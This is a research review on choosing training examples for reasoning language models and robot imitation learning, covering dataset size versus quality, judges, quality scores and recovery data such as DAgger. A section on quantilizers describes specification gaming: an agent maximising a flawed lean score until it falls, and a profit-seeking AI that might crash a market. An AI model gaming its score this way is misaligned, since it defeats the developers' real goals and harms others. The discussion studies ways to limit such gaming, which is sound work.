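Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite view in *NaturalThoughts*. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer questions from a collection of 2.8 million on many subjects, then trained smaller models on its reasoning and answers. They also trained one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the LIMO and s1 datasets. The table gives this model's results. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and the last column is an average over the two tests shown and two broader ones.

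| Training set | Examples | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.0 | 49.1 | 36.9 |
| LIMO | 817 | 34.0 | 56.5 | 42.4 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 36.9 | 59.4 | 44.9 |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 1,000 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 44.7 |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 10,000 | 37.6 | 61.3 | 46.4 |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 100,000 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 50.3 |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 500,000 | 48.3 | 72.3 | 53.5 |

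A thousand randomly chosen examples did better than LIMO and about as well as s1, although the examples in both had been carefully selected. The first thousand examples raised the average score by 7.8 points, far more per example than the next 499,000, which raised it by another 8.8. But a developer who stopped at a thousand would have missed more than half of the improvement, and scores were still rising at 500,000.

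The larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gained less from extra data. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raised its average score by about 3 points, compared with 5 to 6 for the smaller model. This fits the idea that a more capable model has less to learn from its examples, although its high scores on some of the tests also left less room to improve.

Li and colleagues then tested whether selection helps at larger scales. The most reliable method favoured solutions that used varied reasoning strategies, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. With the Llama model, it beat random selection by about 1 point on average at 10,000 examples and 1.4 points at 500,000. With a Qwen model of similar size, the advantage fell from 0.7 points to less than 0.2. Another method chose questions on which DeepSeek-R1 and a weaker model gave different answers, a sign of difficulty.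 It was the best method at 10,000 examples but did worse than random selection at 500,000. All these differences are small next to the 7 points that the Llama model gained from training on 500,000 random examples instead of 10,000.

The same strong model wrote all the examples, however, so the random ones were not weak. The experiment shows that more examples of similar quality help, and that picking the best of them adds little. It doesn't show that a developer should add lower-quality examples.

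### Choosing questions and choosing answers

OpenThoughts, a project that builds public datasets for reasoning, investigated which kinds of selection are worth the effort. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes more than a thousand experiments. In a typical one, the researchers built a dataset of 31,600 examples in a particular way, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it, and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

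Keeping the code questions that a language model rated as most difficult raised the average score by about 6 points compared with random selection. For mathematics, keeping the questions to which a language model wrote the longest responses raised it by about 4. Taking code questions from the two best sources led to an average of 41.3, compared with 36.4 when they came from sixteen sources. The fourteen extra sources had also done worse on their own, so adding them lowered quality as well as increasing variety. The result therefore may not contradict LIMA's finding that varied requests help.

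The choice of answers hardly mattered. The researchers generated twice as many answers as they needed and tried various ways of keeping the better half. In mathematics, the average score was 41.6 with a random half, 40.0 with a half that GPT had checked, and 41.9 with all the answers. No filter did well enough in any subject to justify the loss of data, so they stopped filtering answers and instead collected up to sixteen for each question, which was an easy way to enlarge the dataset.

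The apparent conflict with LIMO, where better solutions added 15 points on the AIME, may come from how much the solutions differed in form. LIMO's worst solutions were bare lists of steps, while its best were long, well explained and full of checks. In the OpenThoughts tests, every answer came from a strong reasoning model and had roughly the same form, so the filters mostly separated right answers from wrong ones. A model may learn from its examples how to work through a problem, and may learn this almost as well from a careful solution that ends in a mistake.

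Successive versions of OpenThoughts show roughly how much the size and quality of a dataset each contribute. The same type of model scored 12.7% on the 2025 AIME after training on an early dataset of 17,000 examples, 25.3% with 114,000 and 38.7% with a million. For the most recent version, Guha and colleagues improved the questions and changed the model that answered them. The score rose to 53.3%, although the dataset had grown only slightly, to 1.2 million examples. Better examples therefore added about as much in that step as the ninefold increase in size had in the one before, but the improved dataset still had more than a million examples.

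### The whole exam and its hardest questions

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, suggest that the disagreement is partly about which questions the researchers test. They compiled results from several other papers, all for models that started from Qwen2.5-32B. Some are scores on the whole 2024 AIME and others are scores on difficult AIME questions only:

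| Training examples | Whole exam | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | | 52.1% |
| 59,000 | 53.3% | |
| 114,000 | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| About a million | | 64.9% |

Training on the 1,000 examples that s1 chose from its pool of 59,000 gave a slightly higher score on the whole exam than training on the full pool. The score on the hard questions more than doubled as the number of examples grew from 1,000 to a million.

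The difference between 56.7% and 53.3% is one problem out of 30, so it is safer to conclude that the other 58,000 examples didn't help than that they did harm. The scores for hard questions are averages over eight attempts, so they are steadier, but they don't keep rising as examples are added, and the score is lower with 114,000 examples than with 10,000.

The rows differ in content as well as size. The thousand examples behind the 28.4% came from OpenR1-Math, a mathematics collection, and are not the thousand that s1 selected. The dataset of 114,000 is an early version of OpenThoughts in which about 25,000 examples cover code, science and puzzles. The dataset of a million includes 600,000 checked solutions from OpenR1-Math, along with unchecked material. Some of the large gain on hard questions could therefore come from the larger amount of mathematics. A clean test would train models on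 random samples of different sizes from one collection and report results on the hard questions separately.

### A theory of when to discard examples

Dohmatob and colleagues also developed a mathematical theory of when a smaller dataset is better. It concerns a much simpler task than writing solutions. Points are scattered around the centre of a high-dimensional space, and a flat boundary through the centre separates those whose correct label is "yes" from those whose correct label is "no". A student has to locate the boundary from labelled examples.

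The labels come from a labeller with a boundary of its own, which may be tilted away from the true one. The labeller gets a point wrong when it lies between the two boundaries, so its error rate depends only on the angle between them:

`error rate = angle / 180°`

A labeller whose boundary is tilted by 18° mislabels 10% of the points.

A selector, with a third boundary, then chooses the student's training examples. It treats points near its boundary as hard and distant points as easy, and keeps a chosen fraction of either the hard or the easy ones. In a stricter version of the theory, it also discards every example whose label differs from the one its own boundary gives. The student fits its boundary to the remaining examples, and its score is the share of new points that it labels correctly.

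Hard examples show most precisely where the boundary runs, but an imperfect labeller is also most likely to get them wrong. When a perfect selector ranks points only by difficulty, the labeller tilted by 18° gets about 42% of the labels wrong among the hardest tenth and practically none among the easiest tenth. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the student does best with the hardest examples if the labeller is excellent and with the easiest if the labeller is poor, provided that data are plentiful, the selector is nearly perfect and the kept fraction is fixed.

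The next question is how many examples to keep. The researchers compared a range of kept fractions in four situations, using a selector that favours hard examples:

| | Strong labeller | Weak labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| Plentiful data | **Keep a small, hard fraction** | Keep everything |

Heavy filtering is the best choice only when there are plenty of examples and their labels are reliable. When data are scarce, the student model needs every example to locate the decision boundary in a high-dimensional space. If the labeller is weak, focusing on hard examples concentrates training on the labeller's mistakes.

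An experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, supported part of this. The researchers trained a model on some of the photographs, then used it to label images and select which ones to train on. Selecting easy images worked better when the first model had learned from 160,000 photographs, but selecting hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million and so labelled images better. When the researchers repeatedly trained models on the models' own labels, performance got worse from round to round if they used all the images, but held steady if they kept only hard ones with valid labels.

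Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain the AIME results, but this part of their argument is less convincing. They treat the starting model as the labeller, and argue that it is strong on the exam as a whole, where a few hard examples are best, and weak on the hardest questions, where more data are better. However, the starting model solved only 16.5% of the exam, which is low for a strong labeller. It also didn't write the solutions, which came from larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, as the researchers mention elsewhere. And the student in the theory begins with no knowledge, like a StarCraft player trained without a base model, whereas the language models had already learned a great deal of mathematics. A simpler explanation is that the starting model knew most of what it needed for the ordinary questions and less of what it needed for the hard ones.

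The theory also gives only limited support to training on the very best examples. Its selector picks examples that are correct and hard. Quality is binary here, in Askell and colleagues' terms, because no correct label is better than another. A developer who followed the theory would look for difficult articles with acceptable summaries. The theory gives no basis for choosing between a brilliant summary of an easy article and a decent one.

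### Keeping only the hardest examples

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) takes the case with plentiful data further. If the labeller and the selector are both perfect and the space has N dimensions, the best plan is to keep only the 2N hardest examples. With 40 dimensions, the student should see 80 examples, whether the pool has 4,000 or 400,000.

A larger pool still helps, because its 80 hardest examples lie closer to the boundary. With P examples in the pool, the student's error is proportional to N/P when it trains on only the hardest 2N, and to the square root of N/P when it trains on all of them. In the example with 40 dimensions, making the pool a hundred times larger divides the error by 100 with selection and by 10 without it. Keeping more than 2N examples raises the error moderately. The error grows with the square root of the fraction kept, so keeping four times as many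 examples roughly doubles it.

These gains are large, but the conditions are demanding. A perfect selector already identifies the boundary exactly, so the developer would need a student only if the selector were too slow or expensive to use, as happens when a large model selects data for a small one. The proof also uses a squared-error loss. Dohmatob describes the slow improvement without selection as typical of such losses. Language models train with a logarithmic loss, so they may have less to gain. When data is scarce, the student should instead train on some fraction of the easiest examples if the selector is accurate, and on all the examples if it isn't.

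In experiments, reasoning models don't consistently learn best from the hardest examples either. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (October 2026), describes several methods that remove very hard examples and concentrate on moderately difficult ones, to match what the model can currently learn. It also cites a study in which the length of the solutions mattered more than the difficulty of the problems. Another study found that solutions can be too long as well as too short, and that the best length increases with task difficulty and decreases as models become more capable.

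Length could explain part of LIMO's success, since hard problems tend to have long solutions, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Li and colleagues selected solutions for their variety of reasoning strategies. These solutions were about as long as those in a random sample, yet the models trained on them did better.

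## Can the best examples be identified?

Training on only the best examples requires a measure that can find them. "Best" can mean the example with the best outcome, the one a judge rates highest, the one that most faithfully records what a person wants, or the one that would most improve the model in training. Developers use difficulty, length and variety of reasoning as stand-ins for quality because these are easy to measure.

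The example with the best outcome, the one rated highest, the one most faithful to a person's preferences and the one that teaches a model most can all be different. Suppose a developer wants an assistant that books flights as a traveller called Ana would, and has records of 100 of her trips. On one trip she risked a 35-minute connection, caught it and arrived three hours earlier than usual, the best outcome of the hundred. A travel agent reviewing the records might rate a cheap direct flight at midday highest. Ana usually leaves two hours between flights because she hates to rush, so an ordinary trip with a long stopover is the most faithful record of what she wants. If the assistant can already book ordinary trips, it might learn most from the trip on which a storm cancelled her first flight and she finished the journey by train.

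### Which demonstrations help a robot

The clearest tests of these differences come from robotics. A robot either completes its task or fails, and people have graded the demonstrations in some public datasets, so researchers can check whether training on the highest-graded demonstrations produces the most successful robot.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, scored each demonstration by its estimated effect on the trained robot. They first trained a policy, the model that chooses the robot's actions, on all the demonstrations. They then let it attempt the task 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot arm, and counted each attempt as 1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed. For every action in an attempt, they estimated how much more probable the action would become if training gave a particular demonstration slightly more weight. This estimate, called an influence function,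 saves retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn. The score combines outcomes and influences:

`score = average over attempts of (outcome × average influence on the attempt's actions)`

A demonstration with an influence of 0.2 on each of four attempts, one successful and three failed, scores (0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2)/4 = −0.1, which makes it a candidate for removal.

In simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, a rival method, DemInf, selected demonstrations with higher human grades than Cupid did, but policies trained on Cupid's selections performed as well or better. Combining the Cupid score with a separate quality measure worked best, and in three of five cases it beat selecting demonstrations by their human grades.

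The gap was wider in a task where a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations the operator slid the bin, and in the rest the operator picked it up and repositioned it first. Agia and colleagues then shifted the weight inside the bin, which the robot couldn't see and which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed. Policies trained on Cupid's selections succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. DemInf gave low scores to the demonstrations that involved picking up the bin, because they varied more, and the policies trained on its selections kept sliding the bin.

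Cupid had an advantage here, because its 25 attempts used the altered bin while DemInf works from the demonstrations alone. But the mixed score used the same attempts and also led to sliding, so the quality measure itself caused part of the problem. In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf. It had learned to associate a white background with pulling horizontally, even when another book lay on top. Cupid raised the success rate from 44% to 84% by removing many of the demonstrations that caused this habit.

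A Cupid score depends on the policy that made the attempts, so in principle it identifies the best examples for that policy alone. But examples selected with a small policy also improved π0, a large general-purpose robot model, when the researchers fine-tuned it on them. They think this is because clumsy movements and unreliable strategies would harm any learner. A stronger test would be to select examples separately for each model and then train each model on the other's selection.

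There is only indirect evidence that the best examples differ between language models. The 817 solutions in LIMO worked far better with a newer starting model than with an older one, but this doesn't show that other solutions would have suited the older model better. Some methods in Yu and colleagues' survey match the difficulty of problems to the model, on the assumption that the best examples depend on the model.

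### Scores based on movement

Cupid can't score anything until someone has trained a policy and watched it attempt the task. Two studies from 2026 used only the recorded movements. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) started from the finding that skilled people move smoothly. It divided an imitator's squared error into two parts: the imitator's distance from the average demonstrated action, and the demonstrators' variation around that average. No policy can remove the second part, but a developer can reduce it by keeping demonstrators who act alike. The drivers who pass an obstacle on different sides present the same problem.

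Their first score, spectral arc length, uses a Fourier transform to split changes in the speed of the robot's hand into slow and fast components. Plotting the logarithm of each component's strength against its frequency gives a curve. The score is minus the length of this curve, so smoother movements score closer to zero. Their second score is the average distance between the hand's path and a simple curve fitted to it. It handles moments of contact separately to avoid penalising the abrupt movements that a grasp requires.

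| Task | Demonstrations kept | Success with all | With best arc length | With smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed transport (simulated) | 50 of 300 | 39% | **55%** | 46% |
| Square nut onto a peg (simulated) | 50 of 300 | **76%** | 72% | 75% |
| Hanging a tool (simulated) | 100 of 200 | 63% | **71%** | 58% |
| Pushing a block (real) | 100 of 200 | 68% | 84% | **88%** |
| Pick and place (real) | 40 of 80 | **76%** | 68% | **76%** |

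The largest gain in simulation was 16 percentage points, on the transport task, using a sixth of the data. Training on a random half of the block-pushing demonstrations gave a success rate of 59%, so the improvement on that task came from the ranking and not from the smaller dataset. The choice of score matters, though. On the tool task, selecting demonstrations by one score beat using the full dataset by 8 points, while selecting by the other fell 5 points short of it. Kulkarni and colleagues also note that a smooth movement can still be a poor way to do the task.

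Sojib, Arthanat and Begum proposed a simpler score in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026). They apply a Fourier transform to the hand's position along each of three axes, square the strength of every component and add up the results. A lower total counts as better. They tested the score with five older adults at a retirement facility, who each gave a robot between 15 and 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave. A general-purpose model fine-tuned on all of one person's demonstrations succeeded 15% of the time on average, and 38% when the researchers first discarded the worst-scoring 40% of the demonstrations. Filtering raised the success rate for every participant, although for one it rose only from 10% to 15%.

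The score may work for a different reason than the one the researchers give. By Parseval's theorem, the squared strengths of a signal's frequency components add up to the sum of its squared values, multiplied by its length. As defined, the score therefore rises with the length of the demonstration and the hand's distance from the origin of the coordinates, and doesn't depend directly on smoothness. Novices tend to take longer, so the score would still rank their demonstrations low. Sojib and colleagues found that it worked better than path length or jerkiness, but a comparison with plain duration would show how much the frequency analysis adds.

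Their results also show how coarse human grades can be. In one dataset, novices demonstrated moving a can, and people graded each demonstration from 1 to 3. The researchers selected half of the demonstrations twice, once by grade and once by their own score. Both selections had an average grade of 2.67, the highest possible for half of this dataset, but the success rate was 71% when selecting by grade and 86% when selecting by score. Both selections must include essentially all the top-graded demonstrations, so the difference comes from which middling ones they include, or from chance.

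In these tests, Cupid's selections led to an average success rate of 53% over eight settings, below the 58% with no filtering. On one version of the task with the square nut, Cupid did clearly worse than DemInf, although Agia and colleagues had found it at least as good. Each team was comparing its own method with its rivals', and the results depend on how well a team sets up the other methods. For a developer, the safest check is to train on a random subset of the same size, as Kulkarni and colleagues did with their real robot.

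### The cost of an inaccurate score

Even a good score matches true quality only partly. Let r be the correlation between the two, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. If both follow a normal distribution, an example that scores one standard deviation above the average is, on average, only r standard deviations above it in quality. The gain from selection shrinks by the same factor:

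`mean quality of the kept examples = r × their mean score`

The top 1% of examples by score have a mean score 2.67 standard deviations above average. If the correlation r between score and quality is 0.5, their mean quality is only 1.33 standard deviations above average, and about 13% of them are in the top 1% by quality.

An inaccurate score is also a reason to filter less strictly. In the trade-off formula, a correlation of r has the same effect on the best choice as dividing c by r. With 100,000 examples, c = 100 and a perfect score, keeping the top 10% was the best of the four options. If r is 0.5, keeping the top 10% gives −0.12 and keeping the top half gives −0.05, so the top half becomes the best choice.

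The robot data show roughly how large r can be. For one set of RoboMimic demonstrations, Sojib and colleagues report an average grade of 1.99 for a random half and 2.67 for the best possible half. The half selected by their score averaged 2.53, which is 79% of the possible gain, while DemInf achieved 56% and Cupid 49%. These percentages measure agreement with human grades, which Cupid was not designed to match.

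*Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems with AI agents, describes four forms of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for a stand-in can weaken its link with the real goal. The shrinkage by r is the regressional form, which appears even under mild selection. Other forms appear as selection gets stronger, and they can do more harm than just reducing the gain.

### When the score favours a flaw

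Suppose a developer keeps the 1% of summaries that a judge scores highest, and the judge likes vivid summaries. In a pool of 100,000, one summary in a thousand, or 100 in total, is vivid because its writer made something up. If all 100 score in the top 1%, they make up a tenth of the 1,000 summaries that the developer keeps. In general, keeping a fraction q of the examples can multiply the frequency of a flaw by up to 1/q.

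Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this limit in her 2016 paper on quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, begins with an AI system whose goal is to make money on the stock market. If it looks only for the most profitable action, it might cause a crash, because its goal doesn't penalize one. A quantilizer instead starts from a trusted range of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

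Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, applied quantilization to demonstrations by ranking them by a score and imitating the top fraction q, which is the same as strict filtering. Filtering reduces the probability of the discarded actions to zero and divides the probability of the others by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If some actions cause harm that the score leaves out, the average amount of that harm can't grow by more than the same factor. Taylor also proved that no strategy that limits this harm equally well guarantees a better result.

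The limit makes it possible to compare the gain from strict filtering with the worst that could happen. In this table, quality is in standard deviations, and the hidden cost averages 0.01 across the whole pool:

| Kept | Mean score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| Top 2% | 2.42 | 0.50 | **1.92** |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
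| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% raises the mean score by 0.70 and the possible hidden harm by 9. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely to be safe, but a hard search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

The guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how much the factors missing from the score can add to an action's value. Suppose half the examples have a hidden benefit of 5 and the other half a hidden harm of 5. These average to zero across the pool, but a filter might keep only the harmful half. Carey proved that when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating all the demonstrations retains a guarantee.

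Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than such agents on all three tasks. A quantilizer that used the top 1% also did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. He had only 380 recorded games, so the top 1% would have been about four games, too few to learn much from.

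MIRI adds that quantilizers depend heavily on the range of actions they start from and behave poorly in repeated games. A developer who filtered each of ten steps separately, keeping the top 10% each time, could make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely, whereas keeping the top 10% of whole demonstrations would make it at most ten times as likely.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a safety measure for AI agents, on the grounds that it restricts all of an agent's planning and would reduce performance too much. The loss can be much smaller when weaker optimisation is used to choose training examples. In the table, keeping 2% instead of 1% lowers the mean score by 0.25 and halves the possible hidden harm.

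### People and models as judges

Most written answers come with no success rate or recorded movement, so a person or another model has to judge them. In 2021, Askell and colleagues found a limit to what people could distinguish. Contractors talked with pairs of models and chose the more helpful and honest response, making about 6,000 comparisons. The models' ratings rose steadily with size from about 200 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

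Strict filtering is difficult because the examples near the cut-off are all good and differ only slightly. If a judge's ratings correlate with quality at 0.5 across a whole pool, they correlate at only about 0.23 within the best tenth. Even a correlation of 0.8 across the pool falls to 0.48. Stiennon and colleagues' preference model showed a similar decline when the summaries came from an improved model.

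Averaging ratings from several people makes it easier to identify the best examples if the raters' errors are independent. If each rater's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the average of four raters has a correlation of 0.76, and the average of ten has a correlation of 0.88. Averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share, such as a preference for long answers, which many people and models may have.

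Studies of reasoning models are consistent with the idea that judges can recognise bad examples but have trouble finding the best ones. Ye and colleagues' grades separated good training solutions from bad ones, but when Guha and colleagues used a GPT model to filter a strong model's answers, it did no better than random selection. A developer with judges like these has good reason to remove the worst examples but less reason to keep only the top 1%.

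### Copying a person's attitude to risk

When an assistant acts for someone, a good example shows what that person wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues studied this for attitudes to risk. Two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is and still choose differently, because one would rather avoid a loss than try for a gain.

A common way to measure this attitude to risk is to ask people about imaginary lotteries. In a set of ten choices designed by economists Holt and Laury, the safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger amount rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payout takes the safer option four times and then switches, while a cautious person switches later. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when the money was real. Higher stakes made them more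 cautious still, but only with real money. An assistant that learned from imaginary lotteries would therefore tend to take more risks than its user does.

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that real choices are better evidence than hypothetical ones, but they also find that some survey answers are useful. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, a simple question about how willing people were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude to risk. That attitude doesn't predict every choice, since a person can be relaxed about catching flights and careful with a pension.

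Real choices lose much of their value if a developer keeps only those that turned out well. Suppose Ana risked a tight connection on 10 of her 100 trips, made it eight times and missed it twice. If those eight successes were also her earliest arrivals, a filter for the best outcomes will keep only them. An assistant trained on them will then always book tight connections and miss one in five, while Ana missed a connection on only one trip in fifty. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn against samples like this and recommend also recording the options that a person turned down.

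### Whose standard counts

Ana might say she wants to save time, yet keep choosing long stopovers. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between the preferences people state, those their choices reveal, and those that would best serve their deeper values. Which preferences should guide an assistant depends partly on its role. If it stands in for Ana, it should copy her attitude to risk, even if a travel expert would choose differently. If it is a tool for getting good results, its developer has more reason to set limits, and some of Ana's choices would then be poor examples.

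Identifying the best examples is harder when a model serves many people. Suppose some raters like short summaries and give them a 7, medium ones a 5 and detailed ones a 2, while other raters give the same scores in reverse. If the two groups are equally large, medium summaries have the highest average, although nobody likes them best. If 70% of raters prefer short summaries, short ones average 5.5, medium ones 5 and detailed ones 3.5. A strict filter on average score then keeps only short summaries, and the model learns nothing about what the other 30% want.

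More raters would make these averages more precise but wouldn't resolve the disagreement. A developer could instead select the best examples separately for each group and label them, so that the model learns to write either kind of summary on request. Each group would then have fewer examples, and someone would still have to decide which kind of summary to give a user who hasn't asked for either.

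## Do the best examples cover what the system will meet?

A skilled operator who teaches a robot to clear a table might drop a cup in 2 of 100 demonstrations. If the developer keeps only the flawless demonstrations, the robot has no example of what to do about a cup on the floor. It will still drop cups, probably more often than the operator did. This is a problem of coverage, meaning how much of the range of situations a system will meet appears in its training examples.

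To learn recovery, the robot needs examples of good actions in bad situations. A filter that scores whole demonstrations by speed, smoothness or outcome tends to remove these examples, because the bad situation lowers the score even if the operator handled it well. Keeping weaker demonstrations only partly solves this, because clumsy operators drop more cups but may also be bad at picking them up.

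### How mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this gap can do. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In situations that the expert reaches, the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε. Its total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to:

`extra cost ≤ T² × ε`

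One factor of T is there because the imitator has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake may cause every later step to go wrong too.

If the imitator can recover, the limit is much lower. Let u be the most that a single mistake can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The limit becomes:

`extra cost ≤ u × T × ε`

In this version, ε is the imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, so ε is low only if the imitator has learned what to do there. If each mistake does harm only on the step where it happens, u is 1 and the limit is Tε.

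With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 100. A limit of 100 guarantees nothing, since the total loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100. The table also gives the exact average loss for an imitator that makes mistakes at the given rate and never recovers from the first one.

| Steps | Error rate | Bad steps if each mistake costs one step | Bad steps with no recovery | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
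| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |

More or better examples of flawless behaviour can lower the error rate, but they solve the problem slowly. Over 100 steps, an imitator that never recovers from a mistake needs an error rate of about 0.02% to do as well as one that has an error rate of 1% but recovers immediately.

### Asking the expert about the imitator's mistakes

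DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a method for collecting the missing corrections. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe it as a loop:

1. Record the expert and train an imitator on the recording.
2. Let the imitator attempt the task, and record the situations that it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these situations.
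4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it and go back to step 2.

In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, so the imitator doesn't spend all its time in situations a slightly better version would never reach. Ross and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the number of rounds needed to reach the lower limit grows roughly in proportion to uT.

One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. The ordinary imitator didn't improve as it received more laps, because the laps were all very similar and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples, so both imitators learned from similar amounts of data from the same expert,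 but the data covered different situations.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. Its imitator often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position that never occurred in the demonstrations. Ross and colleagues found that extra demonstrations didn't help, but an imitator trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck.

*RaC* (2025), a robotics study from Carnegie Mellon University, applies a similar idea to two-armed tasks such as hanging up a shirt and sealing a container lid. People step in when the robot is going wrong, and the robot learns from their recoveries and corrections. *RaC* did better than the previous best method while using a tenth of the data and collection time. The more recovery movements the trained robot made, the better it performed.

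### When flawless demonstrations are enough

The classical limit describes the worst case, and plain imitation often does much better. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitation in terms of the number of demonstrations instead of an error rate per step. It assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation and that the imitator could in principle copy the expert perfectly. If the imitator uses one set of parameters for all steps and trains with the logarithmic loss, the gap between its performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections can't improve on this.

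This is because the logarithmic loss adds up over a whole demonstration. With enough demonstrations, it limits the chance that the imitator departs from the expert even once in a run. If that chance is 1% for a run of 100 steps, the imitator goes wrong on at most one step per run on average (1% of 100), even if it never recovers after departing. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Once they had put the scores on a common scale, longer tasks did not increase the gap between imitator and expert.

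The assumption that the imitator could copy the expert perfectly is often false. A robot may lack a person's range of movement or see less of the scene. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an imitator is bound to make some mistakes, and argues that it therefore has to interact with its environment to learn well. This may explain the results from the two games. The kart's imitator was a simple linear formula applied to a shrunken image, and the planner in Super Mario Bros. had full access to the game's internal state, but its imitator did not.

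Robots have a further difficulty because their actions are continuous quantities, such as angles and forces. An imitator can match a word exactly, but it will always get an angle slightly wrong. If a deviation of one millimetre grows by 10% at each step, it reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially even when the physical system is stable by itself, and that expert data with good coverage prevents this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore looks at changing how people collect demonstrations, including deliberate exploration. Continuous actions do not always lead to exponential growth, though, as the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment showed.

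### Language models that repair software

A language model working as an agent may take dozens of turns to read files, edit code and run tests. Each turn depends on the earlier ones, so the agent has more chances to go off course than a model that answers a single question. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far such agents drift from the expert models they imitate. They converted the history of each attempt into a list of numbers and compared imitator and expert turn by turn. The gap rose sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30 and then kept growing, although the imitators had trained on the expert's runs.

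To collect corrections, they let the weaker model start a task and had the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the weaker model searched for a bug for 29 turns without success, and the expert then found and fixed it. The weaker model trained only on the expert's part of runs in which the repaired code passed its tests. The table shows the results for a model with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

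| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 complete expert runs and 961 takeovers | 39.0% |
| 2,000 complete expert runs and 961 takeovers | **40.0%** |

When takeovers made up half the data, 1,922 examples did better than 3,000 complete expert runs. Early experiments suggested that mixing takeovers with complete runs worked better than using either alone, presumably because the model also needs to see how to start a task well.

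Lauffer and colleagues found two training choices that removed the benefit. When the model also imitated the weaker model's part of each run, its score fell to 31.8%, about where it had started. This supports the idea that useful examples show a good action in a bad situation, and that the bad actions leading up to that situation should only provide context. The score also fell, to 36.4%, when they kept successful runs that contained long repetitive loops, such as reading files 20 times in a row. Fewer than 4% of the runs contained such loops, and all of those runs had passed the tests, so filtering by outcome had not removed them.

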